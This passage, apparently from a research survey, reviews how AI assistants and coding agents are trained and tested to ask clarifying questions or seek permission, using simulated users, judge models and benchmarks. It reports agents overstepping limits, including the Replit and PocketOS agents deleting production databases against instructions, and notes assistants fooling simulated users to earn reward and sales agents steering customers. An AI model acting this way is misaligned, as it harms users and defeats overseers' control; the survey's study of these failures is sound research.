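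The imitation baseline also had far less to learn from. It trained on nine games with an expert, while AssistanceZero trained on one house after another and learned the correct design each time.

### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a proposal for training a chat assistant in the same way:

- Chat messages are the actions, and the user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation.
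- The hidden goal is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection of things people might want.
- A prompted language model plays the user, possibly after further training on real chats.
- A second language model reads the task description and judges whether the conversation completed the task.

They expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. They also expect less deception, since an assistant that fools the simulated user still has to satisfy the judge. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed.

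Other researchers have now built all of these parts. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had most of them, including a simulated user with a hidden goal and a reward for the outcome, two months before the AssistanceZero paper appeared. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining them all in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They had a language model summarise what real users wanted from their conversations in WildChat, and gave the summaries to a simulated user and two judge models, but not to the assistant. The judges scored each conversation as a whole.

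Other papers concentrate on one part. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains models to play users who gradually reveal a given intent. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents against a learned user simulator and rewards them for completing the task. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the users' intents, and the assistant's reward is its average rating across the conversation's turns. In one version the simulated user supplies the ratings, so an assistant that fools the user gets the reward, which a separate judge was meant to prevent.

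The language models in CollabLLM and in Suh and colleagues' work are trained with standard methods, without AssistanceZero's search or its separate predictor of the user's goal. Perhaps language models can do without these, since they start with a good idea of what people tend to want, while the Minecraft networks had to learn that from scratch. But *SWEET-RL* (2025), which trains agents to create things with a simulated partner, found that standard reinforcement learning could generalise poorly there too. Its solution uses extra information, available only during training, to work out which turns contributed to the outcome. AssistanceZero's predictor similarly learns from blueprints that the assistant is never given.

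### CollabLLM

To score a reply, CollabLLM simulates what would happen next. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who has a goal g, such as writing a particular article, and continues the conversation for a few turns. The score of reply m after conversation h is the average over several such continuations:

score of m = average of R*(h, m, continuation | g)

R* is the reward for a whole conversation:

R* = success at the task − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

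The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Averaging over continuations estimates the part of a reply's value that single-turn ratings leave out.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gives a function that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Reply B asks what the user wants. A judge rating helpfulness preferred A. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because A's code was wrong and B contained no code. With two simulated turns, B scored much higher, because the answers to its questions led to correct code.

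Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on these scores with DPO and PPO. Their baselines were the same model without this training and the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows the version trained with online DPO, which recalculates the scores as the model changes.

| Assistant | Similarity to the intended article (BLEU) | Programs that pass the tests | Correct maths answers | Interactivity when writing articles |
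|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the best baseline, which amounts to 2 more working programs and 4 more correct maths answers in every 100. Interactivity rose much more, but training rewarded it directly, so the increase mostly confirms that the training worked. Users also had less to read, because CollabLLM used 13% fewer tokens per conversation than the prompted model.

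Neither baseline had practised these tasks, so the differences in the table could come from the longer horizon or from the extra training. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for the immediate reply. One of these used the same reward as CollabLLM but simulated no further turns. On article writing, the versions rewarded over simulated future turns did better on similarity, length and interactivity. This is good evidence that the longer horizon helps, though it comes from one task with a simulated user.

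Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the amount of computation. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) also found that two turns worked best, and explains that longer simulations add noise from later replies. With the same number of simulated turns, scoring each reply by its own continuation worked better than giving every reply in a conversation the same final score. Training on whole conversations therefore doesn't require simulating each one to its end.

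Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained only on the coding conversations would ask better questions elsewhere. On the reading test Abg-CoQA, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% for Llama, so training made the model much more likely to ask but only a little more selective.

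The study with real users had 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, chosen at random.

| Compared with | CollabLLM's result |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% of participants rated the document 9 or 10 out of 10, against 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.4% less time spent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask | 15.6% less time spent |

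The prompted assistant took longer because it often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it kept repeating them. Another participant said CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given. The time savings suggest that people didn't have to do more work to get the better documents. But the study didn't include an assistant trained on the same tasks with single-turn rewards, so it supports CollabLLM as a whole more than its longer horizon.

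### Choosing between whole conversations

Developers can train a model on raters' choices between two complete conversations instead of rewarding outcomes. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) directly compares this approach with training on preferences over single turns.

They trained a model to teach a simulated student about a topic such as the periodic table. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion, which the teacher didn't know in advance. Despite the paper's title, the preferences used for training came from Gemini Ultra, not people.

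In the single-turn baseline, the rater saw two possible replies and chose the one with the better effect on the whole conversation, so a careful rater would try to imagine what would happen next. The researchers then applied the same kind of training, RLHF with a learned reward, to choices between whole conversations. They also tested MTPO, a new method without a learned reward, which trains the model to produce conversations that a rater would prefer to its current ones. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred each of these two methods to the single-turn baseline, using the better version of MTPO.

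| Size of the teacher model | RLHF on whole conversations | MTPO on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 55% | 72% |
| 3 billion parameters | 82% | 95% |

Only the first column isolates the effect of judging whole conversations, since MTPO also changes the algorithm. That effect was slight for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

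In a second single-turn baseline, the researchers continued the conversation to its end after each of the two replies, and the rater compared the results. When a smaller judge model compared the trained teachers, this baseline did no better than the one that asked the rater to imagine the outcome, and RLHF on whole conversations still beat it 59% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date because they are based on how the untrained teacher would continue the conversation, and training changes the teacher. CollabLLM's online versions avoid this by simulating new continuations as the model learns.

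### Changing one thing at a time

A model that trains on whole conversations usually also trains on its own conversations, whereas single-turn training often uses histories in which another model wrote the earlier replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of these two changes. In its method, REFUEL, the model writes two replies at the same point in a conversation and continues both to the end. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much better one reply is than the other in the long run, and the model learns from that estimate.

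The baselines varied where the earlier turns came from and which replies the model was trained to improve. All started from Llama-3-8B, which was already a finished chat model. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' results with the starting model's. The table shows average win rates over five turns.

| Earlier turns | Training improves only the last reply | Training improves every reply for the final score |
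|---|---|---|
| From an existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| From the model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about 2.5 points, so about half of the improvement is unrelated to the horizon. With 500 test prompts, differences this small could be partly chance, but each change also helped with two other training algorithms. The other half may not come entirely from the longer horizon, because the models in the right-hand column were also trained to reply at every stage of a conversation.

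In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, so a clarifying question couldn't draw out any new information. REFUEL still did better than training on the last reply of the model's own conversations, with win rates of 79.6% against 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% against 80.2% on another. Training over a longer horizon can therefore improve an assistant without making it better at finding out what the user wants, perhaps because its later answers build on its earlier ones.

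Suh and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, which is also the closest to a fair test. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on single replies within real WildChat conversations and, separately, on whole conversations with simulated users, keeping the judge models, scoring rules and training algorithm the same. They then compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations.

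| Opponent | How often the single-turn assistant won |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 68% |
| Trained on whole conversations with a prompted user simulator (three versions) | 57–63% |
| Trained on whole conversations with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages | 49% |

The single-turn assistant beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator, the kind CollabLLM used, and tied with the one trained with a learned simulator. That assistant beat the untrained model 68% of the time, so on this test single-turn training achieved the whole improvement without simulating a user.

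WildBench favours single-turn training, though. It supplies the earlier turns and scores only the final reply, so an assistant can't raise its score by asking a good question earlier. When the assistants had whole conversations with five user simulators, the one trained with the learned simulator scored higher than the single-turn assistant in every case, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

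Suh and colleagues also had 283 people write with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the untrained model 58% of the time. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator did no better than the untrained model, at 51%. The study didn't include the single-turn assistant, so we can't tell from it whether people would notice the advantage of training on whole conversations.

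The language models trained in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters. The results may not apply to the far larger models people use now, which may already be better at planning a conversation.

### Data, horizon and uncertainty

Much of a model's improvement in long conversations can come from simply having more training data. *TurnWise* (2026) tests this by adding synthetic conversations, cut off at different lengths, to a model's fine-tuning data. One of its scores for multi-turn chat rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with only the first turn of each added conversation, and to 21.3 with up to four turns. Roughly 60% of the gain therefore came from having more chat data, even without later turns. Adding the conversations to preference training instead raised the same score by at most 2 points. These models learned from fixed examples rather than simulated outcomes, so the proportion may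 differ for a method like CollabLLM.

The longer horizon makes a difference in several of these experiments, but it doesn't make an assistant serve the user. Shani and colleagues also trained a model to sell cars for the highest price. They note that asking too high a price can look like a bad move on its own but still be part of a good plan for the seller. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trained sales agents and found that 24.4% of conversations ended in a sale with multi-turn training, compared with 21.6% without it. Such an agent may learn to ask excellent questions about what customers want and use the answers to sell them something else. In an assistance game, the assistant also plans over the longer horizon, but the reward it maximizes is the user's.

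The effect of uncertainty about the user's goal is the hardest to measure, because most of these studies don't vary it separately. AssistanceZero gives the clearest sign that it matters. PPO could build a house when the design was known but couldn't help when it was hidden, and planning with predictions of the goal made helping possible. In language models, the best evidence is the kitchen test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, where REVOIR, which has an explicit belief but no training, beat an agent fine-tuned to ask. Some versions of REVOIR didn't beat that agent, so having an explicit belief wasn't enough.

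An experiment could separate the effect of uncertainty about what users want from the effect of a longer horizon. Researchers could train one model on whole conversations with users who state everything they want in the first message and another on whole conversations with users who don't, then compare each with single-turn training on the same requests. If whole-conversation training did better only with the second group, its advantage would come from learning what users want. Gao's results with fixed messages suggest that some of the advantage would remain with the first group.

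## When should an agent that uses tools stop and ask?

A wrong answer in a chat usually wastes a minute of the user's time. An agent that edits files, buys things or runs commands can do lasting damage if it guesses wrong. It was reasonable to answer the Santa question first because the user could correct the answer, but a correction to an agent's action may come too late. An agent can often find out what it needs without asking the user, by opening a file or running a test. It may also discover that the request was ambiguous only at step 30 of a long task, when the user is away.

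### One coding task

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user said will charge customers twice.

The agent was missing a fact about the world, and the logs contained it. Asking the user wouldn't have helped much, because the user didn't know it either. The user's intent was already clear, since no shop wants to charge people twice. Other decision points in the same task do need the user's input. The table extends the example with some invented decision points.

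| Open point | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Do timed-out payments go through? | The request logs |
| Which file handles payments? | The code |
| After three failed attempts, should the shop hold the order or cancel it? | The user, unless the code already handles similar failures one way |
| Should the shop refund customers who have already paid twice? | The user |
| May the agent try the new code on the live shop? | The user, who has to give permission |

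Suppose the question about holding or cancelling the order takes the user 2 minutes to answer, and reading the project settles it half the time. When it doesn't, the agent guesses wrong 40% of the time, and each step it then has to redo delays the user by half a minute.

| When the agent asks, if it still needs to | Answering | Redoing work | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
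| After reading, before writing code that depends on the answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After 10 steps that depend on the answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| After 30 such steps | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The best time to ask is after the agent has looked over the task and before it commits to anything. A late question causes even more delay if the user has left, because the agent may wait an hour for a two-minute answer. That is a reason to collect the open questions after the first reading and ask them together. If a question comes up later, the agent can work on parts that don't depend on the answer, as Shah's robot does when it makes the pie crust before learning which filling the user wants.

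### How much the project can settle

Liu and colleagues looked at 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added in later messages by investigating the project better. The rest required a question from the agent or a correction from the user.

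Their benchmark, TiGanEval, tests the first half. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the code, the records or experiments. The opening instruction states at most two of them. When eight leading models got this instruction instead of the full specification, their success rates fell by between 53 percentage points (GPT-5.6-Sol) and 67. The drop would be smaller in ordinary use, because instructions usually leave out less and TiGanEval counts a task as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements.

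Most failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the one case the user had reported and missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have settled the matter. Prompting them to treat the instruction as evidence raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with carrying it out literally, but they still scored well below what they achieved with full information.

### When a late answer still helps

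*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how much a delay in getting missing information lowers an agent's chance of success. The researchers removed one detail from a task and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work, as if the user had just remembered it. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the detail arrived | The goal, in short tool-use tasks | The data to use, in the same kind of task | The goal, in code repair |
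|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. The paper's abstract generalises this to claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but the code repair results in the last column contradict that. There, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, presumably because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo a chain of tool calls. Some of the repair tasks took only one action, so all five arrival points were the same, which makes that column look flatter than it should. Each column is also based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and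 model.

The same researchers gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. The paper concludes that no model asks at the right time. I think this is likely but not proven, because the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference in those office tasks.

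### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard coding test. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing most of the detail, and another copy of GPT-4o answered the agent's questions using the original report. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89% as well as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B performed 54% as well.

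Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. The researchers then mixed full and shortened reports and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions.

| Model | Encouragement | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Weak | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
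| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it should and less often when it shouldn't. These models are old now, and the test counts only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that reads ten files and then asks a good question counts as having missed the problem. The rule is awkward because Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that reading first worked well. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code and asked about what they couldn't find there, while Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, partly about things the code would have shown them. Qwen needed 6.0 questions per report to learn about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with 4.0.

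A much larger test, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), separates the kinds of missing information. It ran five models on 48 tasks in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and carry out its tool calls. It checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it stayed within what it was allowed to do. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate, which assumes that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

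| What the instructions left out | Finished | Kept to the limits | Both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck, which sometimes leads it to ask. But an agent that doesn't know the limits can finish the task without running into anything that would make it stop. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs.

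The zero is partly a product of the design, because the environments contain tools that break the hidden limits and the scoring holds agents to rules that nobody told them. But some of those rules protect credentials and private profiles, which a careful contractor would leave alone without being told to.

### Information and permission

An agent may ask a user for information ("Which database do you mean?") or for permission ("May I delete it?"). It can get information from many places, and it can stop asking once it is sure enough. Only someone with the authority to decide can give permission, and the agent needs it however sure it is of the answer. Permission also applies more narrowly than information. If a user says that the old branches are the ones ending in "-tmp", the agent can use that all week, but a user who approves one deletion hasn't approved the next.

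The threshold rule can sometimes replace a requirement to get approval. If a wrong deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.9% sure, so in practice it will nearly always ask. But the agent estimates both the probability and the harm, and an overconfident agent can pass even a high threshold. A fixed requirement to get approval still works when those estimates are wrong.

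In the best-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent needed his approval before deleting anything, but a clarifying question would have added nothing because he had already said what he wanted.

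*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the Replit incident among several such incidents and names underspecified instructions as a core cause. That explanation fits the 2026 PocketOS incident better than the Replit one. An agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the instruction didn't confine it to that copy. It deleted the company's production database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

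Ji and colleagues built a benchmark for mistakes of this kind. It has 69 routine operations, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Most of the wordings are deliberately vague and the agents ran without approval prompts, so these are not error rates for everyday work.

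The result about stakes matters more because, in an assistance game, higher stakes are the main reason to stop and ask. Wording that signalled a wider spread of damage barely reduced how often agents acted.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's questions and its requests for approval separately. Earlier benchmarks with simulated users, such as τ-bench and UserBench, mostly cover simple clarification. AppWorld-UL has 516 everyday tasks across nine simulated apps, including shopping, email and payments. In some tasks the request is ambiguous, for example when the user asks to return "the shirt" but has bought several. In others the request turns out to be impossible, or the agent must get approval before continuing. To pass, an agent must complete the task and ask everything it needed to ask.

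| Agent | Ambiguous | Impossible | Needs approval | Combinations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.3% | 55.9% | 67.7% | not given here | not given here |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |

Claude was clearly better at resolving ambiguity, while the other two were somewhat better at getting approval, which suggests that these are separate skills. Seeking approval may look easier than it is, because in some of those tasks the user says in advance when to check back, for instance if a price has gone up, and the agent only has to remember the instruction.

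GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when the prompt included everything the user knew, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. Most of the difficulty is therefore in getting information from the user. In the tasks they failed, the agents asked only 37–40% of the necessary questions.

### Training agents to ask

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make bookings for a simulated customer. The reward has two parts. The first gives the model up to one point for marking off its private reasoning and its clarifying question in the right format, which is supposed to teach it when to ask. The second is a judge model's score of the question for qualities such as relevance and precision, which teaches it what to ask.

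| Training | Tasks completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The gain over the untrained model was large, and conversations got shorter. But DPO did just as well within the margin of error. It was trained on pairs of conversations in which the one with a clarifying question succeeded and the one without it failed, so the contrast between asking and not asking may matter more than the design of the reward.

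The first part of the reward also does little to teach when to ask. It gives full credit only for a correctly formatted question, so a reply that rightly asks nothing earns at most partial credit. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalises needless questions. The test conversations came from the same source as the training data, so it is hard to tell how the model would behave elsewhere.

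*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model to ask questions for it. The setting is τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline and the agent uses the company's tools. After each tool call, the small model asks the customer a question if it judges that the result points to missing information. Its reward works like CIGAsk's information reward, except that it measures how much the customer's answer raises the average log-probability of the tokens in the customer's true goal.

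Asking no question earns zero, so a question that only adds distracting text scores worse than not asking. During training the average reward rose to about 0.15, which means a typical answer made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable. The simulated customer gave details only in reply to a specific question. Otherwise the model could have earned the reward by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

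Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or fewer than three of the 50 tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, an untrained 8-billion-parameter model asking the questions did about as well as the trained one (39.6% against 39.7%), although it asked almost four times as many. The weakest agents had little to gain from any question. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of the tasks with vague requests and only 18% when it knew the customer's full intent from the start.

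This scheme gives no extra reward for asking a question before a serious mistake, and it weights every part of the goal equally. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses the equal weighting for software tasks by measuring which kinds of missing information do most to prevent success, then basing the training objective on those measurements.

Sun and colleagues (2025) train agents to be productive, proactive and personalised, which means finishing the task, asking for what they need without burdening the user, and adapting to the particular person. Berant's model took the penalty for asking a question from its prompt, but few people could specify such a penalty, so an agent that infers a user's tolerance for questions from their behaviour would be more useful.

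### Two kinds of doubt in one prompt

Many developers can't retrain the model they use or see its probabilities. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tries to get a similar effect with a prompt. A shopping agent's single confidence score may be low because hundreds of shirts look alike or because the user never mentioned a colour. The agent should keep looking in the first case and ask in the second. The prompt therefore tells the agent to report two numbers at every step, one for how well the request is specified and one for how likely the next action is to help. If the first number indicates enough doubt, the agent has to ask.

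Matsnev tested five models in a shopping simulator and a household simulator, after removing details from half the tasks. In the household tasks, using the separate numbers instead of a single confidence score raised the F1 score for asking, which penalizes both missed and needless questions, by 73%.

The absolute figures are less impressive. With half of the requests incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 in the household tasks and 0.46 in the shopping tasks. It decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time in the household tasks and 49% of the time in the shopping tasks, where it did no better than chance. Average task success also fell, from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Separating the two kinds of doubt makes sense,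 but these models apparently can't estimate the first kind well enough from prompting alone.

A trained model can do better on at least one test. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague requests in IN3, a collection of vague and clear requests, and chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time.

### Approval prompts and plans in deployed tools

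In commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, settings largely determine when the agent asks permission. According to Ji and colleagues, the options range from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy, and the trend is towards autonomy. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts, and cites approval fatigue as a reason for adding a mode that interrupts less.

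A prompt that people nearly always approve can still be worth showing. If they refuse 7 in 100, the prompts do more good than harm when the average refusal prevents more than about 14 times the harm of one interruption. A prompt before deleting a database easily meets that condition, but one before a harmless search doesn't. This calculation assumes that people read what they approve. Someone who has clicked "yes" forty times in an hour may not notice that the next prompt involves production, so prompts about harmless actions also make the important ones less effective.

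How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Huang and colleagues tested the same five models in four harnesses. When instructions were incomplete, the models asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three, which included Codex. A developer who wants an agent to ask more may therefore get further by changing the harness than by switching models.

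Some coding tools also have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates without changing anything and then shows the user a plan to approve. This combines both kinds of asking, since the user can correct a misunderstanding and give permission in one reply, before any work is wasted. But users can only correct what they understand. The user with the failing checkout would probably have approved a plan to retry timed-out payments, because they had just asked for one. In TiGanEval, plan mode didn't make up for what the models had failed to find out themselves.

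## How well do simulated users and judges stand in for real people?

Only a few of the experiments described so far involved real people. In the rest, a simulator played the user, and a judge model often scored the outcome. An assistant trained this way learns what works on the simulator and the judge.

The simulator has to send the messages that people with a given intent would send, including answers and corrections, and give up when they would. Leaving out typing errors matters little, but leaving out refusals to answer changes how useful it is to ask a question. The judge has to rank outcomes as the user would. Scoring every outcome too high by the same amount does no harm, because it changes no decision. Errors do harm when they depend on something the assistant controls, such as how confident it sounds.

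The Santa request shows how these errors become habits. As before, 70% of users mean the 1947 film, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, and the answer is final.

| Training conditions | Ask first | Answer at once | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic user, accurate judge | 0.90 | 0.70 | To ask |
| Simulated user always names the year in the request | 0.90 | 1.00 | To answer |
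| Judge accepts 80% of wrong names | 0.90 | 0.94 | To answer |

Either error produces an assistant that doesn't ask, which loses 0.2 per conversation with real users. Simulated users can also be more patient than real ones. Suppose half of real users reply "just tell me", and a question bothers people twice as much as the training assumed. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.65, which is less than the 0.7 from answering at once. The assistant should therefore answer at once, but it has learned to ask.

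### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players for their house-building game. They recorded five people in 18 games, half played alone and half with an experienced player helping. Two of the simulated players learned only from the reward for correct blocks. Three learned to imitate the people, each from a different part of the recordings. The other three used piKL, which plans ahead for reward but favours moves to which an imitation model assigns high probability.

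The table shows both reward-driven models and the versions of the others that used all the recordings.

| Simulated player | Prediction error, people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
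| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual move. If the logarithms are natural, piKL typically gave that move a probability of about 14% and PPO about 1 in 200,000. In that case, giving equal probability to each of the game's 20,000 or so possible actions would have predicted people's moves better than PPO did.

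Imitation predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because its errors accumulate. One odd move leads to a position that no recorded player was ever in, where the next prediction is worse. Planning corrected this but predicted single moves slightly less accurately.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested it with the others. The piKL players seemed to produce the best assistants, and the researchers used one of these players to train the assistant that real people later found helpful. This method is hard to apply to chat because nobody has a formula for what a user gains from each message, as there is for what a builder gains from each correct block.

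### Too polite, too clear and too much alike

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated users with people. In it, 451 people played the customer in the 165 airline and shopping tasks of τ-bench, then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
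|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply their details all at once and complain less when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. These people were acting out a script, so a customer who has really missed a flight may be even less like the simulators.

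Simulated searchers also write too much. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that they averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and that the two groups' queries almost never retrieved the same passages.

A simulator can match the average user without reproducing the variety among users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with people on coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap between the simulated and real ranges of behaviour. As a first step towards closing that gap, the paper combines two simulators that behave differently.

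The missing variety affects some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated users differed from the real success rates by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. Across all the shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

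Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because they sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. When the agent failed a task all five times, it had probably been unlucky, so it would tend to do better on another attempt with any user, real or simulated. The overall gap was modest, with the agent succeeding 45.2% of the time with American users and an average of 50% with simulated users on the same selection of tasks.

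Asking a model to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues added their findings to GPT-5-mini's prompt, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some habits moved closer to people's while others moved further away. In *AutoSim*, changing the model's weights closed the gap, but prompting didn't.

### Models trained to imitate users

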